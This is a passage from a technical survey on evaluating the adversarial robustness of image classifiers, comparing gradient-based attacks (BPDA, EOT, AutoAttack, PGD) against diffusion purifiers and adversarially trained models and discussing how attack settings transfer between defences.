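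A loss computed directly from the scores, such as Carlini-Wagner or DLR, fixes this problem. The gradient of a difference between two scores contains no probabilities. DLR is a ratio of two such differences, so multiplying all the scores by 10 does not change its value.

Against a model with moderate scores, the new loss may make no difference. With two classes, the sum above has a single term, so the cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of the score gap times a positive number. The two gradients have the same signs, so PGD under ℓ∞ takes the same steps with either loss. With more classes, the losses differ because cross-entropy combines all the wrong classes while the gap depends only on the highest-scoring one, and which loss is better depends on the model. Cross-entropy nearly always won on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Sheatsley and colleagues, so switching to DLR as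 a precaution would usually have weakened the attack.

### When a step has no useful derivative

Many defences process the input before they classify it. If g is the processing step and f the classifier, the chain rule gives the attacker

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\big|_{z=g(x)},$$

where J_g holds the derivatives of g. Suppose that g rounds every pixel to one decimal place. Moving a pixel from 0.43 to 0.431 leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and wipes out whatever the classifier's gradient contained.

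Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gets round this. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces g with a smooth function, usually the identity, on the backward pass. As *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains, the attacker in effect treats the gradient at the processed image as the gradient at the original one. If the classifier's loss has a slope of 2 at the rounded pixel value of 0.4, the attacker also uses 2 for the original value of 0.43.

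The substitution works well as long as g(x) stays close to x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different processing steps change unaltered images. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression largely preserve the image, and BPDA works fairly well against them. Steps that rebuild the image with a generative model change it much more, and BPDA is far less effective against them.

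BPDA is identical to PGD on a classifier with no processing step, because it has nothing to replace. If the processing step g is differentiable and the attacker can feasibly compute its true gradient, BPDA discards information that the attacker could have used.

### When the defence is random

A randomised defence might crop the image at random or add noise to it. Each run then gives a different gradient, and a step that helps on one run may hurt on the next. EOT averages over K runs:

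$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(f_{r_k}(x),y),$$

where r stands for the random numbers. Consider one pixel whose true gradient is 0.1, under normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the correct sign 54% of the time, an average of 20 runs 67%, and an average of 400 runs 98%. More PGD steps also help, since errors in different steps partly cancel.

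Against a defence without randomness, all K runs return the same gradient, so the attacker does K times the computation for an identical step. If computation is limited, the attack can therefore take fewer steps. AttackBench's limit of 2,000 queries allows 1,000 steps of plain PGD, but only 50 with K = 20.

Attacking a real defence often requires several of these repairs, or a different method. Tramèr and colleagues found both cases among the thirteen defences they broke in 2020. k-Winners-Take-All uses a discontinuous activation function that makes the gradient at any single point misleading, so they estimated a smoothed slope from the model's outputs at many nearby points. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image, so they combined BPDA with EOT. They chose each attack after studying the defence, and other researchers have since begun to automate this search.

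### AutoAttack and its step-size rule

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein took the opposite approach in the same year. Their AutoAttack, now the standard attack on a public leaderboard, runs the same four attacks on every model:

- APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with cross-entropy loss;
- APGD with a DLR loss, aimed at each of several wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, also aimed at several wrong classes, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary;
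- Square Attack, which uses no gradients: it changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's outputs get worse.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Combining them guards against some forms of gradient masking, because the DLR loss still works when the cross-entropy loss is flat, and Square Attack doesn't need a gradient.

APGD adjusts its step size according to how the loss changes. The initial step size is 2ε, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and 80, and more often after that. It halves the step size if the loss rose on fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check. It also halves it if the highest loss found has not improved since the last check, unless it halved the step size at that check. After each halving, it resumes from the point with the highest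 loss found so far.

AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, which drops FAB and Square Attack and runs APGD with both losses and 20 EOT samples per step.

### Attacking a diffusion purifier

Adversarial purification tries to clean the input before classification. The best-known purifier, DiffPure (Weili Nie and colleagues, 2022), uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. It works in three stages:

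1. Add random noise to the input, ideally enough to drown the adversarial change but not the content of the picture.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, with a little fresh noise at each one.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

DiffPure complicates attacks because its output is random and the gradient has to pass through the diffusion model many times. On CIFAR-10 it takes 100 denoising steps, and ordinary backpropagation through all of them needs too much memory. Many evaluators therefore used BPDA instead. Nie's team used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation, so the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

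Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, proposed attacking a shorter approximation of the purifier, which they call a surrogate process. It removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They tested the alternatives on CIFAR-10 using PGD and EOT, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The second purifier below adds no noise during its denoising steps. Accuracies are in percent.

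| Purifier | Gradient method | Denoising step size in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | surrogate | 0.005 | 46.84 |
| DiffPure | surrogate | 0.010 | 50.12 |
| DiffPure | surrogate | 0.025 | 62.93 |
| DiffPure | adjoint | 0.001 | 74.38 |
| Deterministic denoising | full backpropagation | 0.010 | 35.96 |
| Deterministic denoising | adjoint | 0.010 | 70.47 |
| Deterministic denoising | surrogate | 0.025 | 36.41 |

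The step size here is that of the imitated purifier, while PGD's own was 0.007. In the first three rows only the size of the denoising step changes, which reduces the number of steps from 20 to 10 and then 4, and the crudest imitation weakens the attack by 16 points. The fourth row changes both the gradient method and the step size, so its 27.5-point difference from the first row can't be attributed to either alone. The next two rows share a step size of 0.010 and differ only in gradient method. The adjoint method leaves 34.5 points more accuracy than full backpropagation, which suggests that the adjoint method was also the main weakness in the attack on DiffPure.

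BPDA did even worse when Lee and Kim compared it with attacks that backpropagate through the defence or a surrogate of it. Three of the four defences below are generative purifiers. The fourth, DISCO, uses a different kind of network to predict clean pixel values.

| Defence | BPDA | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Yoon | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

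GDMP is almost 9 percentage points more accurate than Yoon's purifier under BPDA, but more than 9 points less accurate under the stronger attack, PGD with EOT. GDMP guides the denoising back towards the input image. This is meant to help, but Lee and Kim found that under PGD with EOT it lowered accuracy from 38.44% to 24.06% with one kind of guidance and 6.88% with another. Their BPDA tests did not show this harm, because accuracy was between 74% and 76% with either kind of guidance or none.

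SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion, appeared to help against AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The classifier kept 57.76% accuracy with SODEF and 53.69% without it. With full gradients, accuracy with SODEF fell to 49.28%, below that of the undefended classifier.

It is hard to get a usable gradient by other means. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that used the gradients of a stand-in network. The attack did no better than random noise, perhaps because the stand-in did not capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

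### A reversal between two kinds of defence

Lee and Kim also ran both PGD and AutoAttack against three adversarially trained models and three purifiers, one of them their own. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with classifiers of the same architecture and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in percent:

| Defence | Kind | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (2021) | adversarial training | 66.01 | 63.38 |
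| Gowal (2020) | adversarial training | 65.93 | 62.76 |
| Pang | adversarial training | 64.95 | 61.04 |
| Lee and Kim | purification | 55.82 | 70.47 |
| DiffPure | purification | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| Yoon | purification | 33.48 | 59.53 |

AutoAttack is stronger by 3 to 4 points on every adversarially trained model, while PGD with EOT is stronger by 15 to 26 points on every purifier, so neither attack is stronger across the whole table. Which defence looks best also depends on the attack: Lee and Kim's purifier ranks first under AutoAttack but fourth under PGD with EOT. Within each kind of defence, however, the order is the same under both attacks.

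With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, all three purifiers beat all three adversarially trained models under AutoAttack but lost to all of them under PGD. The best purifier lost by only 0.16 points. Under ℓ∞, adversarial training comes out ahead if each defence is scored by its worse result, because the purifiers do worse under PGD than under AutoAttack.

Lee and Kim's comparison of PGD with AutoAttack is less reliable for adversarially trained models than for purifiers. AutoAttack ran for 100 steps. PGD ran for 20 steps against the adversarially trained models and for 200, with 20 EOT samples per step, against the purifiers. More PGD steps might have closed some of the small gap on the adversarially trained models. The extra steps may have helped PGD on the purifiers, but the gap there is much larger.

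AutoAttack's version for randomised defences omits FAB and Square Attack, but including them would probably not have made it much more effective against Lee and Kim's purifier. When run separately, each attack left accuracy at about 89%, compared with 90.16% on unaltered images.

### Does randomness upset the step-size rule?

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, found the same gap on DiffPure when both attacks used full gradients, so poor gradients can't be the whole explanation. Under ℓ∞, accuracy was 42.2% against PGD with EOT and 62.7% against AutoAttack with EOT. They point out that APGD differs from plain PGD mainly in its automatic step size, and suggest that the defence's randomness may interfere with the step-size adjustment.

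It is easy to see how that could happen. If the noise is large, the measured loss rises or falls mostly by chance, and about half the steps show a rise. That falls short of APGD's three-quarters, so it would halve its steps at nearly every check. After the check at step 80 it would be moving by 0.5/255 at a time, while Lee and Kim's PGD keeps moving by about 1.8/255. APGD would also keep returning to the point with the highest recorded loss, which might only have had a lucky draw. (Shrinking steps are not bad in themselves, because they can help an optimiser average out noise.)

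Li and colleagues didn't test whether randomness causes the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, and the evidence is mixed. Lee and Kim found that the gap grows as DiffPure adds more noise, as one would expect if randomness were the cause. But in Li's results the gap also depends heavily on the norm: it is 20.5 points under ℓ∞, 9.6 under ℓ1 and 3.1 under ℓ2, although the purifier is equally random in all three.

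Du, Hill and Cai (2026) present a more serious difficulty in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They ran APGD and PGD on DiffPure with exact gradients, 100 steps and 20 EOT samples. DiffPure's accuracy was 42.75% under APGD and 41.76% under PGD. For a second diffusion purifier, the figures were 35.29% and 35.48%. If APGD's step-size rule failed whenever a defence was random, APGD should have left accuracy much higher than PGD did.

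The number of steps doesn't obviously explain the difference from Li's result. Li and colleagues used 200 PGD steps, and increasing this to 400 didn't make their attack stronger. The two teams also used different classifiers and denoising procedures, and Du and colleagues corrected faults they found in earlier attack code. Running APGD with a fixed step size on both versions of DiffPure would show whether APGD's step-size rule causes the difference.

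*DiffAttack* (2023) explains more broadly why AutoAttack fails on purifiers, citing vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Its attack adds a loss that suffers less from the gradient problem than the classification loss. But DiffPure still had 61.57% accuracy against this attack when Du and colleagues rescored it, much more than against either APGD or PGD with exact gradients.

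### Where purification stands now

Estimates of DiffPure's robustness have fallen as attacks have improved. For a larger classifier on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues list robust accuracy of 81.40% under BPDA, 71.29% in the original evaluation with adjoint gradients, 51.13% with Lee and Kim's surrogate and 45.83% with their own attack. Their attack uses checkpointing, which saves only the images between denoising steps and recomputes each step during backpropagation, to get the exact gradient without running out of memory. Raising the number of EOT samples from 20 to 40 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

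Such an attack takes a great deal of computing. Li and colleagues had to run the denoising network 400,000 times for one image. Du and colleagues report that checkpointing keeps memory use constant but doubles the running time. The amount of computing required helps explain why the weaker evaluations lasted so long.

Du and colleagues obtained their results of 42% to 43% with a smaller classifier. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, their attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with 40.93% and 44.39% in the original evaluation. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall is large. An older kind of purifier, which uses an energy-based model, fell from 54.90% in its original evaluation with BPDA to 6.08%. However, Du and colleagues had to retrain it with a smoother activation function to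 compute the gradients.

Under the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, purification is much less robust than the best adversarial training. ADBM, the purifier of Li and colleagues, reached 47.7% robust accuracy, while the strongest adversarially trained model they tested reached 70.72%. They attacked each kind of defence with the stronger method against it, which was PGD with EOT for the purifiers and AutoAttack for the rest. In Lee and Kim's tests, putting a purifier in front of one adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% with moderate noise and to 52.97% with more.

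Purifiers do better than adversarially trained models when the attack uses a norm those models were not trained against. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, the purifier ADBM kept 63.3% accuracy, while the best model trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 32.29%.

The noise also makes scoring unreliable, so it is still hard to say how much of the remaining robustness is real. An input that the purifier usually handles correctly may fail on one run by chance. Du and colleagues therefore save the final adversarial images and purify each one 50 times before deciding what the defence predicts. In three trials on the same 60 images, single runs gave accuracies from 48.33% to 58.33%, while 50 runs gave 55.00% to 58.33%. The attack from *DiffAttack* had a published result of 46.88%, but with Du and colleagues' scoring it left 55.49% accuracy on single runs and 61.57% on 50. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in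 Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the right treatment of randomness as still under debate.

Some newer purifiers deliberately add more randomness. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, found that accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as they increased the share of fresh noise at each denoising step. They interpret this as greater robustness, but it could equally mean that EOT needs more samples when the gradient is noisier. An attack that raised the sample count along with the noise would help distinguish between these explanations.

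Evaluators have largely adopted the stronger attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) argues that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, so it uses 200 steps of PGD with 20 EOT samples and exact gradients. It keeps AutoAttack with full gradients for comparisons with adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) points out that when a purifier cleans an image by following a gradient of its own, the attacker has to differentiate through that gradient as well. *NADD* (2026), however, still uses the adjoint method where full gradients are out of reach, and acknowledges that its gradients are not exact.

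## Attack settings tuned on one defence and used on another

Changing only the size of the denoising steps in an attack on DiffPure moved the purifier's measured accuracy by 16 points. Reusing settings tuned on one defence to attack another saves computing time and makes the comparison look uniform, but if the settings suit one defence better than the other, they can determine which looks more robust.

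### Transfer loss

Let $h_i$ be the settings that give an attack its highest success rate on defence i, and let $S_j(h)$ be its success rate on defence j with settings h. The success lost by borrowing i's settings for use on j is

$$T_{i\to j}=S_j(h_j)-S_j(h_i).$$

Call this the transfer loss (a label of convenience, not an established term). Here is an invented example, with success rates in percent:

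| Settings tuned on | Success on D1 | Success on D2 | Success on D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| D2 | 58 | 52 | 25 |
| D3 | 40 | 45 | 70 |

Compared with settings tuned on each defence, the attack settings tuned on D1 lose 2 points on D2 and 50 points on D3. The loss can differ by direction, as D3's settings lose only 20 points on D1. An evaluator who tuned on D1 and kept those settings would report robust accuracies of 40% for D1, 50% for D2 and 80% for D3, so D3 would appear the most robust. With settings tuned on each defence, the figures are 40%, 48% and 30%, and D3 ranks last.

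The transfer loss can't be negative if $h_j$ is the best setting for j. In practice, people tune with a limited number of trials and inputs, so a setting tuned on another defence sometimes does better on j than the one tuned on j. Poor tuning on j also makes the loss look smaller than it is.

Few studies tune an attack's settings on one defence and then test them on another. More often, studies compare tuned settings with the attack's defaults, or with one setting shared by every model. Carlini and colleagues point out that defaults come from tests on older defences. The gap between default and tuned settings is therefore a kind of transfer loss, from an unknown mixture of past defences to the one being tested. Nearly all of AttackBench's scores come from default settings, so they may include this loss.

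### Why the best step size varies

Suppose that an attack changes a single feature by plain gradient steps, moving it by α times the gradient in each round. Near a peak of the loss at δ*, the loss is approximately

$$L(\delta)\approx L(\delta^*)-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(\delta-\delta^*)^2,$$

where the curvature κ says how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is κ(δ* − δ), so each step changes the remaining distance $e_t=\delta^*-\delta_t$ to

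$$e_{t+1}=(1-\alpha\kappa)\,e_t.$$

The attack converges only if α is below 2/κ, and it reaches the peak in one step if α is exactly 1/κ.

If one model has κ = 10 and another differs only in having a loss 100 times as large everywhere, the second has κ = 1,000 but is no harder to fool. The best step size for the first model, 0.1, multiplies the distance by −99 on the second, so the attack overshoots and bounces between the edges of its budget. The best step size for the second, 0.001, removes only 1% of the remaining distance per step on the first, so 37% is left after 100 steps.

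Normalising the gradient removes this dependence on scale. If the attack uses only the gradient's sign, each step moves the input by α on both models. The step size must still be large enough to cover the distance, because N steps cover at most Nα. It can't be too large, because the attack can't reliably settle much closer to a peak than α. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, α must be at least 0.08/255 to reach the edge of the budget from the original input. It can be several times larger before the steps become too coarse. Extra steps widen the workable range, because a smaller α can then cover the same distance.

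Curvature still matters after normalisation, because a sharper peak needs finer steps at the end. A step size that starts large and shrinks works on many models without tuning, because it passes through a suitable value at some point. APGD shrinks its step size with a halving rule, and other attacks use a fixed schedule.

### One setting for six models

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, measured how much several attacks suffer when their settings are poor. They also introduced an attack with only one main setting. It starts from an image that the model already assigns to a wrong class, usually far from the original. A binary search between the two images finds a point on the boundary between correct and wrong labels, and the attack then walks along the boundary towards the original image x. From its current point x̃, it chooses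 the step δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\|x-\tilde x-\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x+\delta\in[0,1]^d,\;\; b^{\top}\delta=c,\;\; \|\delta\|_2^2\le r.$$

Here b is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which the attack estimates from a gradient, and c sets how far to move in that direction to stay on the boundary. The attack's only setting is the trust region r, which caps the size of the step. C&W, by contrast, has to balance misclassification against the size of the change, and its learning rate has to suit the model.

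The tests covered five defended models and one ordinary network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Brendel and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 images per model, with five repetitions and as many as 96 settings (for C&W). As a baseline for the sensitivity tests, they gave each attack eight settings and five repetitions and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They then took parts of this effort away:

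| Change to the tuning | Brendel's attack | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| One setting instead of eight | about 4% worse | about 4% worse |
| One setting and one repetition | 15% to 19% worse | similar |
| The same setting for all six models | no further loss | a further 16% worse |
| Setting wrong by a factor of 10 | less than 15% worse, even at a factor of 100 | almost 50% worse |

PGD was less sensitive to the learning rate than C&W, but it also got much worse when the learning rate was too small. Larger errors in the learning rate made C&W fail completely.

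C&W searches for the smallest successful change, so Brendel and colleagues score it by the median size of the changes it finds, and these percentages are not success rates. They also don't measure the loss from tuning settings on one model and using them on another, but the 16% can serve as a rough lower bound on the average loss. If the shared setting was the best single choice on average over the six models, no setting tuned on one of them can have a smaller average loss.

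The distance to the boundary may explain C&W's sensitivity better than the scale of the gradient, which probably isn't the cause because C&W's Adam optimiser already adjusts for it. In the same experiments, the median ℓ2 change that Brendel's attack needed varied 18-fold between models, from 0.09 to 1.62. A learning rate that suits the nearer boundary could be much too small for the farther one.

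Even with settings tuned for each model, the order of DDN and C&W changed with the dataset. DDN found smaller changes on the three MNIST models and the CIFAR-10 model, while C&W found smaller ones on both ImageNet models. The median change was 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for C&W on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and 0.24 for DDN and 0.14 for C&W on the ordinary ImageNet network.

Logit pairing, one of the six defences, shows how much a better evaluation can change a verdict. It is a variant of adversarial training that works on the model's class scores. Its creators claimed 27.9% accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, but Brendel and colleagues cite a later evaluation that found 0.6%. In their own tests, tuned PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of only about 10/255. PGD can therefore break this defence without any special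 adaptation. These three figures don't show how far the original claim depended on badly chosen settings.

### Tuning an attack for each of twelve models

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) automates the tuning of the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which looks for the smallest change to an input that fools the model. FMN shrinks its budget by a few percent if the current input fools the model and enlarges it by a similar amount if not. It then takes a gradient step within the new budget. *HO-FMN* makes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, whereas the original FMN uses only one of each.

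They allowed three losses (cross-entropy, DLR and the plain gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one) and three optimisers (plain gradient descent, Adam and its variant AdaMax). Gradient descent could use either a smooth decay of the step size or a schedule that cuts it when progress stalls. That makes 12 configurations. For each configuration and model they searched over the learning rate and other numerical settings such as momentum:

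1. Run the attack with 8 settings spread over the allowed range, and record the median size of the successful changes.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts this median for settings not yet tried, along with its uncertainty.
3. Choose the next setting where the model predicts a good result or is very unsure, run the attack, and update the model.
4. Stop after 32 trials and keep the best setting.

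The 12 target models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, came from the public leaderboard RobustBench and were all trained with versions of adversarial training. Mura and colleagues tuned the attacks on one set of images and tested them on another 1,000. On each model, they compared the default FMN with the tuned attacks (the best three configurations on CIFAR-10 and the single best on ImageNet). The best tuned attack lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 to 3.9 points more than the default did on the CIFAR-10 models, and by 1.9 to 2.6 points more on the ImageNet models.

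These gains barely affect the ranking of the defences. The nine CIFAR-10 models have the same order under default FMN (74.4% down to 63.5%) as under the tuned attack (71.7% down to 59.6%). On ImageNet, tuning only separated two models that had tied. The ranking changed so little because the default settings, which were too weak, overstated robustness by a similar amount for every model.

The best configuration differed between models, though one combination was best or nearly best on every CIFAR-10 model. Gradient descent with a smooth decay and the DLR loss was best on six of the nine models and among the top three on the rest, where it needed a median change at most 0.7% larger than the best configuration did. On ImageNet, the plain score gap did best on two models and AdaMax with DLR did best on the third, where even the third-best configuration needed changes 26% larger than the best.

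The numerical settings varied much more. For the combination that did well on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate ranged from 0.031 to 0.299, compared with a default of 1. On two ImageNet models, the search chose learning rates of 0.083 and 10 for the same loss, optimiser and schedule. The lowest and highest of these rates, 0.031 and 10, were the limits of the search range, so the best values may lie outside it.

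Transfer loss may be small even when the best learning rates differ tenfold. If performance is nearly flat over a wide range of rates, a search with 32 noisy trials may pick almost any of them. Mura and colleagues recommend repeating the search for each new model, but they did not test settings tuned on one model against another, which would show whether repeating the search is worth the time. Tuning one configuration took them about 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for one run of the attack.

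They suggest that DLR did well because its denominator makes the loss less dependent on the model's scale, which makes the step size easier to tune. That would apply to an attack that uses the size of the gradient, but under ℓ∞ their attack uses only its sign, so the scale should hardly matter. The denominator also changes the gradient's direction, which may be why DLR did well.

APGD, which sets its own step size, did almost as well as the tuned FMN without any search. The better of its two versions (cross-entropy or DLR) was slightly stronger than the tuned FMN on two CIFAR-10 models, and on the other models it left accuracy at most 1.4 points higher. On models like these, an automatic step size seems to replace most of the tuning. FMN still has the advantage that a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

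### A search on one model, tested on others

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran the missing comparison in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*. Their method chains several attacks together, each starting from the previous one's output. Between attacks, it pulls the input back if the combined change exceeds the overall budget. A genetic algorithm searches over the choice of attacks, their order, and the budget and number of steps for each. With six ℓ∞ attacks and an option to do nothing, a chain of three has about 90 million possible versions. The algorithm starts from random chains, scores each by its success with a penalty for the number of gradient computations, and combines and mutates the better ones.

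Mao and colleagues did not include the step size in the search. They reasoned that it depends on the number of steps, so they set it with an adaptive rule from APGD.

They first searched on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found a chain of three attacks. The first two are rounds of a multi-targeted attack, which tries each wrong class in turn, with 50 and then 25 steps. The third is 125 steps of PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. They then ran this chain on other models and compared it with chains found by a new search on each model. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under ℓ∞ attacks.

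| Target | Borrowed chain | Chain searched on the target |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 51.19 | 51.10 |
| Adversarial pre-training | 54.82 | 54.69 |
| MMA | 40.87 | 40.69 |
| JEM | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| Semi-supervised adversarial training | 59.45 | 59.38 |
| VGG16 architecture | 42.22 | 42.13 |
| DenseNet architecture | 49.90 | 49.90 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 55.91 | 55.74 |
| MNIST | 88.32 | 88.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.59 | 17.54 |
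| ImageNet, adversarial training | 38.30 | 38.21 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 19.41 | 19.27 |

The first five rows are different CIFAR-10 defences, and the rest change the architecture or the dataset. The borrowed chain is never more than 0.19 points weaker, or 19 images out of 10,000. On DenseNet the search returned the same chain. The chains from the other searches also began with the multi-targeted attack, but their later attacks and step counts varied. On MNIST, for instance, the second attack estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

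This loss is far smaller than the gaps between defences, so the borrowed chain ranks them in the same order as the chains searched on each one. But most of the targets are adversarially trained, like the source. The automatic step size also removes one of the settings most likely to transfer badly, and the chain's three stages may compensate for one another. Mao and colleagues say there is "no guarantee" that their chains carry over between defences, and they recommend using a diverse pool of strong attacks to make this more likely.

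The best settings also depend on the attacker's access. Mao and colleagues repeated their search for attacks built on one network and used on another whose gradients the attacker cannot see. All six chains they found began with a single small FGSM step and later included a momentum attack. None used the multi-targeted attack that opened every full-access chain. Mao and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks may transfer poorly. They give no results for the full-access chain in this setting, so it is unknown how much less effective reusing it would be.

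### Rebuilding the attack for each defence

A search can do more when the targets are less alike. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool called Adaptive AutoAttack, which can change the loss, the attack algorithm and its parameters, and the way gradients pass through the defence. It works in three stages:

1. Find a version of the model that is easier to attack. The tool tries removing individual layers or replacing their backward pass with an approximation (BPDA). It scores each change with APGD.
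2. Try 64 attacks with different losses and parameters on 100 images. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images, and repeat until one attack is left.
3. Set aside the images that this attack fools and search again on the rest, until there is a sequence of three attacks.

The simplified model serves only to produce adversarial examples, which count as successes if they also fool the real defence. (Mura and colleagues describe the tool as leaving the attacks' hyperparameters alone, but its search space does include step sizes, step counts and restarts.)

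Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences. AutoAttack is the same for every deterministic defence, so the difference measures the cost of not adapting. They gave AutoAttack BPDA where a defence needed it. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results with ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255, as robust accuracy in percent:

| Defence | Kind | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
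| Gowal | adversarial training | 62.80 | 62.79 |
| Wu | adversarial training | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| Zhang | adversarial training | 59.64 | 59.56 |
| Wu with random rotation | randomised input | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| JEM with JPEG compression and altered outputs | obfuscated gradients | 15.27 | 5.24 |
| Stutz | rejects suspicious inputs | 77.64 | 39.54 |

Across five adversarially trained models, the search never gained more than 0.08 points, and every attack it found was a variation of APGD. On ten other entries, it gained between 3.0 and 50.8 points. Stutz's model led this group by almost 15 points under AutoAttack, but it ranked below all three adversarially trained models once the attack could adapt. With a sequence of eight attacks instead of three, its accuracy fell further, to 26.87%.

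Part of this gain comes from new combinations outside AutoAttack's four attacks, such as Square Attack with a DLR loss, rather than from better settings. Tuning parameters alone also helps. When Yao and colleagues searched over the parameters of PGD, C&W, DeepFool and FGSM, the attacks they found were on average 5.5% stronger than the best of the four with library defaults.

BPDA needs a replacement function for the backward pass. Yao and colleagues tried several, and their results show that a function that works better against one defence can be the weaker choice against another. Thermometer encoding is a defence that converts each pixel value into a series of on-off values. Its accuracy was 18.5% when the attack replaced the encoding with the identity and 3.7% with a small two-layer network trained to imitate it. Against the defence with JPEG compression, the identity worked better, leaving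 accuracy at 84.0% compared with 86.2% for the two-layer network. Yao and colleagues explain that a trained replacement can overfit when it learns from limited data.

Settings that make an attack strong against one defence can make it less effective against another. One of the defences they attacked flags inputs on which the model is suspiciously confident. A fairly weak version of PGD evaded it because the model was not overconfident on the adversarial examples. PGD reduced accuracy to 3.07%, compared with 6.25% under AutoAttack.

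Tramèr and colleagues had argued a year earlier that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own tuning. This claim can be checked by comparing the tool with hand-made attacks on three defences. The tool did better on Stutz's model, leaving 26.87% accuracy where the hand-made attack left 31.6%. It did slightly worse on the other two, leaving 2.31% where the hand-made attack left 0.16%, and 3.07% where it left 0%. The tool therefore beat or came close to the hand-made attack on each defence, although Yao and colleagues agree that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

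The tool also has its own settings, including a time limit for each attack. One defence combines adversarial training with the k-Winners-Take-All activation function. With a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 64.91%, and the search reduced it only slightly further, to 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image instead of at most 3, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The shorter limit worked well on most of the other defences, but an evaluator who kept it here would have called this defence robust.

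### The surrogate as a setting

An attacker who can't see the target's gradients must also choose which surrogate to build the adversarial examples on. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested this choice with nine attacks and 181 models. Each attack was run with undefended surrogates and three defended ones: the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended models in the collection, as measured by AutoAttack with full access.

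The table shows the average error rate of the targets over the nine attacks, in percent, with the median model as the defended surrogate.

| Dataset | Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 5.98 | 77.41 | 26.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | defended | 12.28 | 14.82 | 21.28 |
| ImageNet | undefended | 24.22 | 57.43 | 32.38 |
| ImageNet | defended | 28.34 | 30.04 | 32.56 |

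On average, attackers did better when they matched the defender's choice. This matters for published rankings because, according to Fenaux and colleagues, earlier benchmarks of these attacks used only undefended surrogates. The best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points, while the best with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points. The earlier benchmarks therefore made defended models look safer against transferred examples than they were.

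For each attack, the undefended surrogates were the ones its creators had used, if they named any. If the creators also tuned their attacks on those models, the defended surrogates were at a disadvantage, and these figures may understate how much matching helps against defended targets.

The choice of surrogate also changes the ranking of the attacks. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack was OPS with undefended surrogates, Admix with the least robust defended surrogate, and VNI-FGSM (an iterative descendant of FGSM) with the other two defended surrogates. Two weak attacks, BIA and SSAH, did better with undefended surrogates even against defended ImageNet targets, but by at most 1.6 points.

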